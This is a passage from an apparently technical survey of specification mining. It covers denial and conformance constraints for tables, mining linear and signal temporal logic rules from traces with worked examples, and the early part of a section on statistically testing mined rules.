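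### Denial constraints

A denial constraint lists conditions that must never all be true at once. Each condition compares two values, or a value and a constant, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. The values may come from one row or from two. "ZIP → state" becomes

not (ZIP₁ = ZIP₂ and state₁ ≠ state₂).

Chu and colleagues use the language for rules that functional dependencies cannot express. One says that of two people in the same state, the one with the lower salary cannot have the higher tax rate:

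not (state₁ = state₂ and salary₁ < salary₂ and rate₁ > rate₂).

Another, about single rows, says that nobody's tax exemption exceeds their salary.

This greater range makes the search far larger. Two rows with m columns have 2m cells, and six operators can compare any two of them, which gives 6 × 2m × (2m − 1) conditions. Any set of conditions is a candidate rule. The tax table's 15 columns allow 245,760 candidate functional dependencies, compared with 2^5,220 candidate denial constraints built from 5,220 conditions. FASTDC, the miner of Chu and colleagues, avoids testing each candidate by recording which conditions each pair of rows meets and then searching for the smallest sets of conditions that no pair meets in full. Comparing all pairs takes time that grows with the square of the number of rows. *Efficient Denial Constraint Discovery with Hydra* (Bleifuß, Kruse and Naumann, 2017) presents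 a method that reduced this to linear growth in experiments.

*Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits et al., 2020) gives three reasons to allow some violations here too: the data may contain errors, a correct rule may have exceptions, and requiring an exact fit tends to produce contrived rules. It also warns that different definitions of "almost satisfied" can give very different results. For example, suppose a rule says that rows with the same ZIP code must have the same state, and a table has 100 ZIP codes with ten rows each. If one row has the wrong state, deleting it removes every violation and only 0.1% of the rows. But that row violates the rule in just 9 of the 499,500 pairs of rows, or 0.0018%, so a tolerance that is strict for rows can be very loose for pairs.

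Chu and colleagues rank the mined rules to help experts choose among them. Each rule's score is a weighted sum of its brevity and its "coverage", which is higher when pairs of rows meet more of the rule's conditions without breaking it. On the eight tax records, "ZIP → state" gets a coverage of 0.98 and "first name → gender" about 0.8. That order is right, but the evidence for it is thin, because only two pairs of people share a ZIP code and only one pair shares a first name. Most of the gap arises because people in the table share a gender more often than a state.

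### Conformance constraints

Neither functional dependencies nor denial constraints can do arithmetic. Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, show why this matters with five flights from a dataset that omits the date of arrival. All times are in the same time zone, and the last column follows from the others:

| Departure | Arrival | Duration (min) | Arrival − departure − duration (min) |
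|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

In the first four rows, the duration is within five minutes of the difference between the two times. A functional dependency from the two times to the duration fails if two flights with the same times have slightly different recorded durations. A denial constraint can compare two values but cannot subtract one from another.

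A conformance constraint can express the relation. It has the form

lb ≤ F(row) ≤ ub,

where F is a weighted sum of numerical columns, and lb and ub are its lower and upper bounds. In the flight rule, the weights are 1 for arrival, −1 for departure and −1 for duration. The smallest and largest values of F in the training data would be the obvious bounds, but one odd row could stretch them. Fariha and colleagues instead use the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean:

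lb = μ − 4σ, ub = μ + 4σ.

If the values are normally distributed, about 99.99% of them lie within these bounds. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most one training row in 16 lies outside them, whatever the distribution.

A row within the bounds has a violation score of 0. For any other row, the score depends on its distance from the nearer bound:

violation = 1 − exp(−distance/σ).

A row one standard deviation beyond the bound scores 0.63, and a row three standard deviations beyond it scores 0.95. For the four daytime flights, μ is −0.5 and σ is 3.6, so the bounds are about −15 and 14. The overnight flight is about 1,423 minutes, or 390 standard deviations, below the lower bound, so its score is effectively 1. Yet its record is correct. The plane landed the next day, and adding the 1,440 minutes in a day changes −1,438 to 2. The flight breaks the rule only because the four training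 flights all landed on the day they left.

With several constraints, a row's total is a weighted average of its scores, with more weight on constraints with a smaller σ. If groups within the table follow different trends, the miner can split the table by any column with at most 50 distinct values and mine each part separately. A row then scores 1 automatically if its value in that column never appeared in the training data, such as a flight in August when the training flights ran from May to July. *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (2023) later mined separate constraints for majority and minority groups.

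### Why the discarded components give the strongest rules

The miner has infinitely many weighted sums to choose from. Fariha and colleagues explain which ones are useful with a dataset of three points, (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2). With standard deviations rounded to one decimal place, four possible sums give these rules:

| F | μ | σ | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
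| Y | 2 | 0.9 | −1.6 to 5.6 |
| X − Y | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| X + Y | 4 | 1.7 | −2.8 to 10.8 |

Y is close to X in all three points. The point (0, 4) does not fit this pattern, but it satisfies the rules for X and for Y. It breaks the rule for X − Y, where its value of −4 is 16 standard deviations below the bound. Together, the rules for X and Y allow an area of about 46 square units, while those for X − Y and X + Y allow about 11.

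Subtraction works here because X and Y rise together, so most of their variation cancels. Fariha and colleagues prove more generally that if two sums have a correlation ρ of at least 0.5 in absolute value, some combination of them has a smaller standard deviation than either. A row that goes against the trend, such as one high on X and low on Y, stands out more on that combination than on either sum, by a factor of at least 1/√(2(1 − |ρ|)). For the three points, ρ is 0.97 and the factor is about 4.

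Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds such combinations all at once. It replaces the columns with uncorrelated weighted sums, called components, and ranks them by variance, σ². Analysts usually keep the high-variance components, which account for most of the differences between rows, and discard the rest. The low-variance components are the useful ones for mining rules, because a sum that stays almost constant over millions of rows reveals a relation that those rows share. If every column has a mean of zero, the last component has the smallest standard deviation, σ, of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to at least 1. Without that condition, shrinking the weights could make σ arbitrarily small.

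PCA also avoids the exponential search. The miner adds a column of ones to allow for constants, multiplies the table by its own transpose to get a small square matrix, and computes the eigenvectors of that matrix, which supply the weights. Running time grows linearly with the number of rows and cubically with the number of columns. Datasets of six million rows took a few seconds. However, the miner can find only linear relations between numbers.

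The resulting rules can be hard to read. On the full airline data, the miner did not return the simple flight rule. It returned

0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0.

This rule combines the simple rule with a second one, that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile (500 miles per hour). The combination varies less than either part, so it is the better detector. But an expert would endorse the two simple rules immediately and would first have to separate the combined rule into its parts.

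### The airline experiment

Fariha and colleagues tested the method on flights from 2008. They mined constraints from daytime flights only, meaning those with an arrival time later than their departure time, and left the arrival delay out of the mining. On the same flights they trained a linear regression, a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict the delay. They then applied both the constraints and the model to other flights:

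| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute prediction error (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Training (daytime) | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| Other daytime | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| Overnight | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| Mixed | 8.87% | 38.60 |

The average for overnight flights is well below 100%, presumably because such a flight breaks only some of the constraints. Even so, violations rose more than a thousandfold, and the prediction error more than quadrupled. The mixed flights add little evidence, because a blend with about 32% overnight flights would produce both of their figures.

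The researchers built this split to show the effect, removing every overnight flight from the training data and then testing on overnight flights. The model was also linear, so it relied on the same kind of relation that the miner detects. They then ranked 1,000 of the mixed flights by violation. Every flight with a high violation had a high error, but so did a few with low violations. Since the sample combined daytime and overnight flights, this result largely repeats the contrast between the two groups. The simple check "arrival is earlier than departure" would flag the same overnight flights, but somebody would have to think of it first, whereas the miner found an equivalent automatically.

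Fariha and colleagues argue that constraints suit this task better than estimates of how likely a row is. If all the training flights were short, a likelihood-based detector might flag a long daytime flight as unlikely, even though the model predicts such flights well. The long flight still satisfies the rule about arrival, departure and duration.

In a second experiment, the rows came from motion sensors worn by 15 people. The researchers trained a logistic regression to recognise each person from data on lying, sitting and standing, then mixed in data on walking and running. The classifier's loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the average violation. As in the first experiment, the researchers chose the shift and the model was linear. The variety of the training data also affected the rules. Standing data hardly broke the rules mined from running, with an average violation of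 0, while running data broke the rules mined from standing with an average of 0.71.

### When two models agree on the training data

The miner can predict the model's errors even though it uses neither the model nor the delays. To see why, suppose that arrival − departure − duration were exactly zero for every training flight. Adding a multiple of this expression to the model would then leave every prediction on the training data unchanged, so training would give no reason to prefer one version over another. For the overnight flight, the expression equals −1,438, so adding just 0.04 times it would shift the predicted delay by 58 minutes.

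Fariha and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let C be the class of models that the learner might return, D the training rows and Y their correct answers. A new row t is unsafe if C contains two models f and g such that

f(D) = g(D) = Y but f(t) ≠ g(t).

Their smallest example has the training rows (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), with the answers 1, 2 and 3. The linear models "the second column" and "the first column plus the second" both fit these rows perfectly. They predict 4 and 5 for the row (1, 4), so that row is unsafe. The row (0, 4) is safe because every linear model that fits the training data predicts 4 for it. The constraint "the first column equals 0" separates safe rows from unsafe ones.

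An ideal constraint of this kind always exists. A row t satisfies it when any two models in C that fit the training data give the same answer on t. Every training row satisfies this constraint, and exactly the unsafe rows violate it, because it restates the definition of unsafe. Writing it in a usable language is hard because it refers to every pair of models in C. In the small example it reduces to a weighted sum, but for other classes of model there may be no set of bounded sums that separates the safe rows from the unsafe ones. If C contained every possible function, every row outside the training data would be unsafe, and the ideal constraint would be a list of the known rows. Large neural networks can fit almost any training set, so for them the definition comes close to marking every new row unsafe, which would make it useless.

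Fariha and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result that needs no ideal constraint. Suppose that a sum F is exactly zero on all training rows, that some model f in C fits them, and that f + F is also in C. Then any row on which F is not zero is unsafe, because f and f + F agree on all the training rows but disagree on this one. Some unsafe rows may still satisfy the constraint F = 0. Real data are noisy, however, and Fariha and colleagues extend the idea to them informally. The proof does not cover bounds of four standard deviations. They call their definition liberal, since one pair of disagreeing models is enough to make a row unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce either model.

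### False alarms and missed cases

A model can still make a correct prediction for an unsafe row. For example, a row with an odd flight duration breaks the rule even if the model ignores duration. Fariha and colleagues reply that the miner should be cautious because it has no information about which columns the model uses, and because the correct answers may later depend on a column that the model ignores. This is a fair defence, but it does not tell users how many false alarms to expect. One of their own examples is a self-driving car that alerts the driver to take over, where frequent false alarms would be a hazard. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) notes that using violations as a measure of trust assumes that the constraints always hold.

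The method can also miss nonlinear relations. For example, if the training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, every weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so its bounds are about −2.8 and 2.8. The centre of the circle satisfies all of these bounds, even though it is a distance of 1 from every training point.

Fariha and colleagues answer that breaking a linear relation in the data is still a warning sign when a model transforms its inputs in nonlinear ways. That is a good reason to use linear rules with a nonlinear model, but it does not help with the circle, which has no linear relation to break. For such cases they suggest kernel PCA, which searches for nonlinear combinations, though they tested only the linear version.

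### Improvements since 2025

Recent work on denial constraints has focused on large and changing tables. Martin, de Almeida and colleagues report in *Discovering Approximate Denial Constraints in Large Databases* that earlier miners often produce thousands of uninformative rules. Their program, LIMA, estimates the properties of rules from samples of the data and applies a stricter definition of a valid rule. It handled more rows and columns than competing programs, and its precision, the share of returned rules that are correct, was several orders of magnitude higher. *EviDC* (2026) covers how to update the rules as a table changes. Language models can now propose rules too, as in the systems described by Glock and colleagues and in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025).

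Rules can also be learned from many tables at once. *Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) runs statistical tests on large collections of tables to find rules that also work on tables outside the collection. Each rule first checks whether it applies to a column, for example by testing whether at least 85% of the values score above 0.75 on a classifier that recognises country names. It then flags values in that column that score below 0.01, such as the misspelling "Liechstein". The wide gap between the two thresholds protects unusual but valid entries. Existing classifiers give low scores to rare first names such as "Omayra", so flagging every low score would treat these names as errors.

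Chen and colleagues found their rules more accurate than the alternatives they tried, including GPT-4, which is now several generations old. No expert has to adapt the rules to each new table, whereas older miners mostly return candidate rules for a person to check. But each rule covers the values of a single column, so it can catch a misspelled country but not an arrival time that contradicts the departure time and the duration.

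## Mining rules about time from traces and signals

The chorale rules covered only neighbouring time steps, and the rules for tables ignored order. Many useful rules link moments that are further apart. A robot may have to visit an office before it empties its bin, or a driver may have to brake within two seconds of exceeding a certain speed. Temporal logic can express both rules. Methods for mining such rules use traces, which are sequences of events, or signals, which are measurements taken over time.

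### Rules about the order of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what happens at each step of a trace. Its formulas combine basic statements, called propositions, with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators, which logicians abbreviate as X, F, G and U:

- "next p" means that p holds at the following step.
- "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step.
- "always p" means that p holds now and at every later step.
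- "p until q" means that q holds now or at some later step, and that p holds at every step before then.

Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, use the example of a robot that collects rubbish from an office and empties it into a container. The table shows three short runs of such a robot, where h stands for the hallway, o for the office, c for the container and w for a wet area:

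| Formula | Run A: h h o h c | Run B: h h c h o | Run C: h h o w c |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually c | true | true | true |
| always not w | true | true | false |
| (not c) until o | true | false | true |

Run B breaks the last rule because the robot reaches the container before the office.

Logicians first used LTL for runs that never end, but recorded traces do end, which changes the meaning of some formulas. For example, "always eventually p" means that p keeps recurring on an endless run, but on a finite trace it means only that p holds at the last step, because there is no later step where p could hold.

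### Rules about measured quantities

LTL covers the order of events but not the time between them. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives two traces of a scheduler, a program that decides which task a computer runs next. In both, the first task starts and finishes, then the second does. The first task takes 3.5 time units in one trace and 12.5, well past its deadline, in the other. No LTL formula can distinguish the traces, because their events occur in the same order.

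Signal temporal logic (STL) compares measurements with thresholds and puts time limits on the operators. Suppose a car records its speed and the position of its brake pedal once a second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 52 | 58 | 64 | 61 | 55 |
| Brake pedal (% pressed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The formula "always[0, 4] speed ≤ 70" means that the speed stays at or below 70 from second 0 to second 4. It is true here, but so is the same formula with a limit of 65, which the car only just meets. The robustness score, written ρ, measures this difference. For a single comparison, it is the distance from the threshold:

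ρ(x ≥ c) = x − c and ρ(x ≤ c) = c − x.

"Not" reverses the sign of a score, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. For "p until q", each moment in the interval gets the smaller of q's score at that moment and p's lowest score up to then, and the final score is the largest of these.

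| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| always[0, 4] speed ≤ 70 | lowest of 18, 12, 6, 9, 15 | 6 |
| eventually[0, 4] speed ≥ 65 | highest of −13, −7, −1, −4, −10 | −1 |
| speed ≤ 65 until[0, 4] pedal ≥ 20 | at second 3, the smaller of 10 (pedal) and 1 (speed) | 1 |

A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it doesn't, and a score of exactly zero is inconclusive. Given the first score, the formula would stay true even if every speed reading were wrong by almost 6 km/h. The third score is harder to interpret because it compares kilometres per hour with percentages of pedal travel, so using different units could change the result. Rescaling the signals to a common range before mining reduces this problem.

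### Fitting the numbers in a fixed rule

The simplest mining task starts from a formula with one number missing. Take the rule "whenever speed exceeds 60, brake within τ", or in STL

always (speed > 60 ⇒ eventually[0, τ] brake).

In each of three recorded drives, the car exceeds 60 km/h once. The driver brakes 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 seconds later, respectively, and keeps braking until the speed is back below 60. With τ = 1.0, only the first drive satisfies the rule, and with τ = 1.2, the first two do. The tightest value for which all three satisfy it is 1.5 seconds, the longest delay.

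Raising τ can only make this rule easier to satisfy, so a program can find the limit by repeated halving even when nobody can read the delays off the data. Starting from a range of 0 to 4 seconds, it tries 2 (fits), 1 (fails), 1.5 (fits), 1.25 (fails), and so on until the remaining range is narrow enough. The answer depends only on the slowest driver, and a fourth drive with a delay of 1.6 seconds would break the rule.

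With two missing numbers there is usually no single tightest rule. Let the speed threshold vary as well: "whenever speed exceeds v, brake within τ". Suppose that each car gains 10 km/h every second until the driver brakes, so that the drivers brake at 69, 72 and 75 km/h. A lower threshold starts the clock earlier and lengthens every delay:

| Threshold v (km/h) | Delays (s) | Tightest τ (s) |
|---|---|---|
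| 50 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 | none, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best pairs lie on the line τ = (75 − v)/10. Pairs above the line fit all the drives but are looser than necessary, and pairs below it fail on at least one drive. No rule on the line implies another. For example, a car that cruises at 65 for three seconds without braking breaks the rule for 60 but not the rule for 70. A car that accelerates from 60 to 70 in 0.4 seconds and brakes one second later satisfies the rule for 60, with a delay of 1.4 seconds, but breaks the rule for 70.

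The three drives give no reason to prefer one point on this line. An engineer could choose a threshold that matters for other reasons, or use a known bad drive to decide. If cruising at 65 is dangerous, the rule for 60 is useful and the rule for 70 is not. Asarin and colleagues added such free parameters to STL and gave a geometric method for finding the whole region of values that fit a signal, according to *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues, 2017).

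### Filling templates and solving constraints

When the structure of the rule is also unknown, a user can supply a template with blanks, such as "always (? ⇒ eventually ?)". The miner fills the blanks with every combination of events and keeps the formulas that hold on all the traces. With ten kinds of event, the template produces 90 formulas that use two different events. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, also called *Specification Mining*, Wenchao Li used templates to mine rules from simulations of digital circuits and then used the rules to locate bugs.

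Templates need no bad examples, but they return many empty rules. For example, the rule "Whenever the robot enters the wet area, it eventually visits the office" holds on runs A and B only because the robot never enters the wet area in either run.

A more general method uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Neider and Roy describe how Neider and Gavran applied one to traces labelled good or bad:

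1. Set the formula's size to n = 1, where size is the number of distinct parts, counting each proposition and each operator.
2. Create true-or-false variables for the unknown structure, such as "part 3 is an *until*" and "part 3 applies to parts 1 and 2". Create others for the truth of each part at each step of each trace.
3. Add conditions that make the structure a proper formula, follow the meaning of the operators, and make the whole formula true on every good trace and false on every bad one.
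4. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, read the formula off the variables. If not, increase n by one and repeat.

The result is guaranteed to be a smallest formula that fits the labels. For noisy data, the miner can turn some conditions from step 3 into preferences and have the solver satisfy as many as possible.

The smallest formula that fits the runs is not always the intended one. Suppose run A is good and runs B and C are bad. The intended rule, "(always not w) and ((not c) until o)", has eight distinct parts. But "eventually (o and next h)" has only five and also fits, because the robot steps from the office into the hallway only in run A, so the miner will never return the intended rule from these three runs. A fourth good run, h o c, would rule out the accidental formula.

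Ho and colleagues extend such miners to handle timing by adding propositions. In the scheduler example, "the first task started at most five time units ago" is true when the task finishes on time and false when it finishes late. Once every pair of good and bad traces differs in some proposition, their method discards the delays and runs an ordinary LTL miner. They prove that the method finds a separating formula whenever a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, could separate the traces.

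### Decision trees and evolutionary search

A program can learn a formula from labelled signals by building a decision tree of simple tests. It tries many tests of the form "always[a, b] x < c", picks the one that best separates good signals from bad, and repeats the process within each branch. It then joins the tests along each path that ends in a group of good signals with "and", and joins the paths with "or". The method is fairly quick, but the formulas grow with the tree.

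Evolutionary search treats formulas as a population. The program of Nenzi and colleagues begins with simple formulas, such as "eventually x > k", and some random ones. It fits each formula's thresholds and time limits, then selects the better half of the formulas and creates new ones from it, mostly by swapping random parts between two formulas and occasionally by making a random change, such as reversing an inequality. After fitting the new formulas, it keeps the best of the old and new ones and repeats the process.

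To compare formulas, the program uses their robustness scores on the good and bad signals:

G(φ) = (mean score on good signals − mean score on bad signals) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

Suppose one formula scores 4 and 6 on two good signals and −5 and −3 on two bad ones. The means are 5 and −4, both standard deviations are 1, and G is 4.5. A formula that scores 1 and 9 on the good signals and −8 and 0 on the bad ones has the same means, but both standard deviations are 4 and G is about 1.1. Dividing by the sum of the standard deviations favours formulas that leave few signals near the boundary. The program also penalizes longer formulas when choosing which ones survive.

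### Ship tracks and patients' breaths

Nenzi and colleagues tested their program on 2,000 artificial ship tracks from an earlier study, half of them normal and half anomalous. Each track has 61 positions. One of the formulas it found was

x₂ > 22.46 until[49, 287] x₁ ≤ 31.65,

where x₁ and x₂ are the ship's coordinates. Normal ships keep x₂ above 22.46 until x₁ has fallen to 31.65. In one kind of anomalous track x₂ drops too early, and in the other x₁ never falls far enough. The formulas made no errors on tracks that the program had not used for mining, while those of a decision tree misclassified about 1%. The tree's accuracy was almost as good, but the example that the paper prints contains nine separate "always" and "eventually" tests, and few people could say what it means.

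Real medical signals were harder to classify. Patients on a ventilator sometimes try to breathe in without triggering the machine, and repeated failures can damage the lungs. The dataset described 288 breaths, half of them ineffective in this way, by the airflow and its rate of change. The researchers cut the recordings to about two seconds or less so that a monitor could raise the alarm early. The evolutionary program misclassified 17% of the breaths and the decision tree 23%.

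One mined rule for ineffective breaths was that, at some point between 0.31 and 1.30 seconds, the airflow is at least −670 or its rate of change is at most −94. This agrees with the medical description of a small hump in the airflow while the patient breathes out. The error fell to 5% with complete breaths rescaled to equal length, but waiting for a breath to finish rules out an early warning. All the breaths came from one patient, so the test does not show how well the rule would work for other patients.

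### A database of ten million formulas

In *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, Saveri and Bortolussi (2024) search for a formula's structure and its numbers together. Their method relies on a measure of how similar two formulas are in meaning. A program computes each formula's robustness score on many random signals, multiplies the two scores for each signal and averages the products. The average is high if the formulas tend to be true and false on the same signals, even if they look quite different.

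Each formula then gets a list of 1,000 numbers, each measuring its similarity to one of 1,000 reference formulas. The researchers computed these lists for about ten million formulas with at most five symbols and three variables. Building this database took about 20 hours, but it can be reused for every later task.

To mine a rule, an optimisation algorithm proposes a list of 1,000 numbers for which it expects G to be high. The database returns the stored formula with the closest list, and the program computes that formula's G on the labelled signals. The algorithm uses the result to make a better proposal, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving.

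On five datasets of 70 to 2,000 signals, average error ranged from 0 to 7%, and every search took less than 15 seconds. Earlier methods took 22 to 73 seconds, though part of the speedup came from running every step on a graphics processor. The researchers chose which formula to report by its error on the test data, which makes the reported error rates somewhat too low.

For the ship tracks, the program found

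x₂ ≥ 23.19 until x₁ ≤ 32.56,

which is almost the rule from 2017. Two very different searches arrived at the same pattern, so it probably reflects the data and not a quirk of either method. The reported accuracy is less clear. A recall of 1.00 means that the rule accepted every normal track and raised no false alarms, and a precision of 0.97 means that 3% of the accepted tracks were anomalous. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous tracks, those figures imply an error of about 1.5%, but the paper gives 7%.

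### Learning from good examples only

Both of these searches need labelled anomalies, which are often unavailable. With only good traces, the miner has to avoid returning either the formula "true" or a bare list of the traces. As described earlier, it can do this by looking for a strongest formula within a length limit. Neider and Roy describe a program that searches for such a formula by inventing bad examples.

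Suppose the good runs are h h o h c and h o c. The program might start from "true" and choose a run that "true" accepts, such as h h h h h, as an artificial bad example. A constraint solver then finds a short formula, such as "eventually o", that accepts the good runs and rejects this one. That formula still accepts h c o, so h c o becomes the next artificial bad example. The solver may then find "eventually (o and eventually c)". The program stops when no formula within the cap is stronger than the current one.

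The result depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of two parts, "eventually o" and "eventually c" both fit and neither implies the other, so there are several strongest formulas, just as there were several tightest pairs for the drives. With a cap of five, the program can reject "(eventually o) and (eventually c)" because "eventually (o and eventually c)" is stronger and no longer. If the cap were large enough to spell out both runs, the result would again be a list of them.

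Another approach, by Chou and colleagues, gives each formula a penalty that is lower when the formula describes the examples tightly. Neither approach adds evidence about which runs are wrong, so the run h c o may be acceptable but missing from the data.

### What is proved about the difficulty

Finding a smallest LTL formula that separates good traces from bad ones is NP-hard, even for very small parts of the logic, so an algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Trying all formulas in order soon becomes impractical, because in the part of LTL without "until", the number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each extra symbol.

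Raha and colleagues therefore do not guarantee a smallest formula. Their program first generates formulas that fix the order of events, such as "eventually (o and eventually next c)", and their counterparts for "always". It then combines them with "and" and "or". In the robot example, the "eventually" formula rejects runs in the wrong order and "always not w" rejects runs through the wet area, so joining the two with "and" rejects all the bad runs. If time runs out, the program can usually still return a formula that fits, though it may be longer than necessary.

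Another obstacle remains however fast the computer is. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) show in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* that for most parts of LTL, no finite set of finite traces can single out a formula. For example, if the longest trace in a set has n steps, "eventually p" and "p holds within the first n steps" have the same truth value on every trace in the set, so the traces cannot distinguish the two formulas.

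Some very restricted languages avoid this problem. If formulas may use only "next" and "and", three labelled traces are enough to identify "p and next p": a good one in which p holds at both steps, a bad one in which p fails only at the first step, and a bad one in which p fails only at the second. If formulas may also use "or", these traces are no longer enough, because "(p and next p) or q" can fit them too. Limiting the length of formulas also helps, because it leaves only finitely many to tell apart.

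### Mining how values change

LTL miners need propositions, which someone normally has to choose. Kouteili and colleagues' method builds them from raw numbers. One of their test games is FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. A trace lists only the coordinates of the player, the goal and the holes after each move.

The program first works out how each value changes. For the single step from 1 to 2, a solver may return a useless function such as x − x + 2, so the program then looks for functions that fit several steps at once. The steps 0 → 1, 1 → 2 and 2 → 3 give x + 1. If several functions fit a step, the program chooses the one that fits most often across all the traces. It then rewrites each trace using propositions such as "x increases by 1" and "the player's position equals the goal", and passes the traces to an LTL miner.

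The shortest formula that separates wins from losses is often just "eventually reach the goal", which does not mention holes. Kouteili and colleagues therefore search for two formulas, one starting with "eventually" and one with "always". In their worked example, two wins and two losses gave the right goal but also the accidental rule "never move up". A player program built from these rules walked down into a hole. When the researchers added that loss and mined again, the new rule excluded two of the three holes, and the player fell into the third. After they added that loss too, the rule excluded all three.

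In the main test, the miner learned from 12 wins and 12 losses, and the resulting player won all 50 games on boards it had not seen. Three programs that learned by imitating winning play won between 32 and 42 of 50, even with 1,000 wins from varied boards. The comparison is not quite even, because the miner also received lost games, while the imitators received a list of the available moves, which the miner had to discover.

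The choice of examples still mattered. In a cliff-walking game, rules mined from a single board with a one-row-high cliff led to wins in only 17 of 50 games on varied boards, while rules mined from varied boards led to wins in all 50. For blackjack, the researchers had to supply the threshold of 17, at which a player should stop drawing cards, because the miner only compares values that appear in the traces. A natural extension would be to have the miner fit thresholds, as STL miners do.

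### Asking a person about chosen traces

The accidental rules in these examples disappeared once the right trace was added. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that looks for such traces deliberately and asks a teacher to label them as acceptable or not. The teacher needs to know what the system should do but doesn't need to know formal logic.

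1. The teacher labels a few initial traces.
2. The program generates all formulas up to a given size, keeps those that fit the labels and takes a shortest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and searches for a trace on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent, and it discards the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, the teacher labels the trace. The program discards every formula that gives the wrong answer and replaces the hypothesis with the rival if necessary.
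5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no rival is left.

In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the program's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come at some time after each pickup. The program shows the teacher the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the hypothesis allows but the intended rule forbids. The teacher rejects the trace, so the program discards the hypothesis.

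Roy and Huang prove that this procedure always ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is within the size limit and the search for distinguishing traces is complete. They tested it on 36 target formulas. For 20, any sequence of events was possible, and the other 16 came from simulated environments, such as a taxi game, that allow only some sequences. The learner found every target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for the first group and 12.5 for the second, including the labels for ten initial traces. For the largest targets, about 21 labels were enough to choose among roughly four million generated formulas.

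Comparing all the rivals was important. When the learner stopped after the first three rivals produced no question, it succeeded in 92 of 100 runs in the first group but only 40 of 80 in the second. Random tests did not reliably reveal the failures. Across four ways of ordering the rivals, 60 random traces exposed all 44 wrong formulas in the first group but only 3 of 135 in the simulated environments, where random moves rarely reach situations in which two formulas differ.

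The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "something required is missing". When the learner used hints to narrow its search, correct ones reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but wrong ones lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Hints that only changed the order of the rivals did not harm the full procedure, even when wrong.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. A person might well mislabel a trace, and since the learner permanently discards every formula that contradicts a label, one wrong label could remove the correct formula. The experiments also set the size limit one above the target's size, which a real user would not know. Raising the limit by one more increased the time for the largest targets from about 9 seconds to 70, and memory use from 0.7 to about 3.5 gigabytes.

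## Testing whether a mined rule will hold on new data

Mined rules fail on new data when they are so strict that genuine items violate them or so loose that every item satisfies them.

Suppose a miner records the shortest and longest duration among 999 flights. If the next flight comes from the same source, its duration is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has 2 chances in 1,000 of falling outside the range (ignoring ties). Rules in other rule languages can fail much more often, as when 13% of the patterns in the ten new blues songs broke the rules mined from 20 others. A rule can also be too loose. If a typing error stretches an age range to 430, the range accepts every genuine age and many false ones. Genuine data cannot reveal this fault because they satisfy the rule. Finding it requires items that should break the rule, such as synthetic items or rows with scrambled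 values.

### Mining, test and calibration data

A standard safeguard is to divide the genuine data at random into three parts:

1. The miner searches the mining data for rules.
2. A program counts how often items in the test data violate each rule, and the user drops the rules that genuine items break too often.
3. With the remaining rules fixed, the program scores the calibration data and uses those scores to set the alarm threshold.

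The threshold needs fresh data because some rules pass the test partly by luck, and their violation rates in the test data then look too low. Items with a common origin, such as breaths from one patient or passages from one chorale, should all go into the same part of the data split, because otherwise the held-out data partly repeat the mining data.

Splitting the data can make true rules harder to detect. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011), which concerns rules about things that tend to occur together, notes that a rare rule may appear in only one part of the data. Even if it appears in both, each part has fewer examples, which makes a true rule harder to distinguish from noise.

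### The margin of error for one rule

Suppose an engineer fixes a rule before looking at the test data, and X of the n test items violate it. The observed violation rate is p̂ = X/n, and the true rate in the population is p. If the items are independent draws from that population, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that p exceeds p̂ by more than a given amount.

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, which states that a positive quantity reaches c times its average with a probability of at most 1/c. Applied to e^(t(np − X)) for any t > 0, where E stands for the average, it gives

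P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) × E[e^(t(np − X))].

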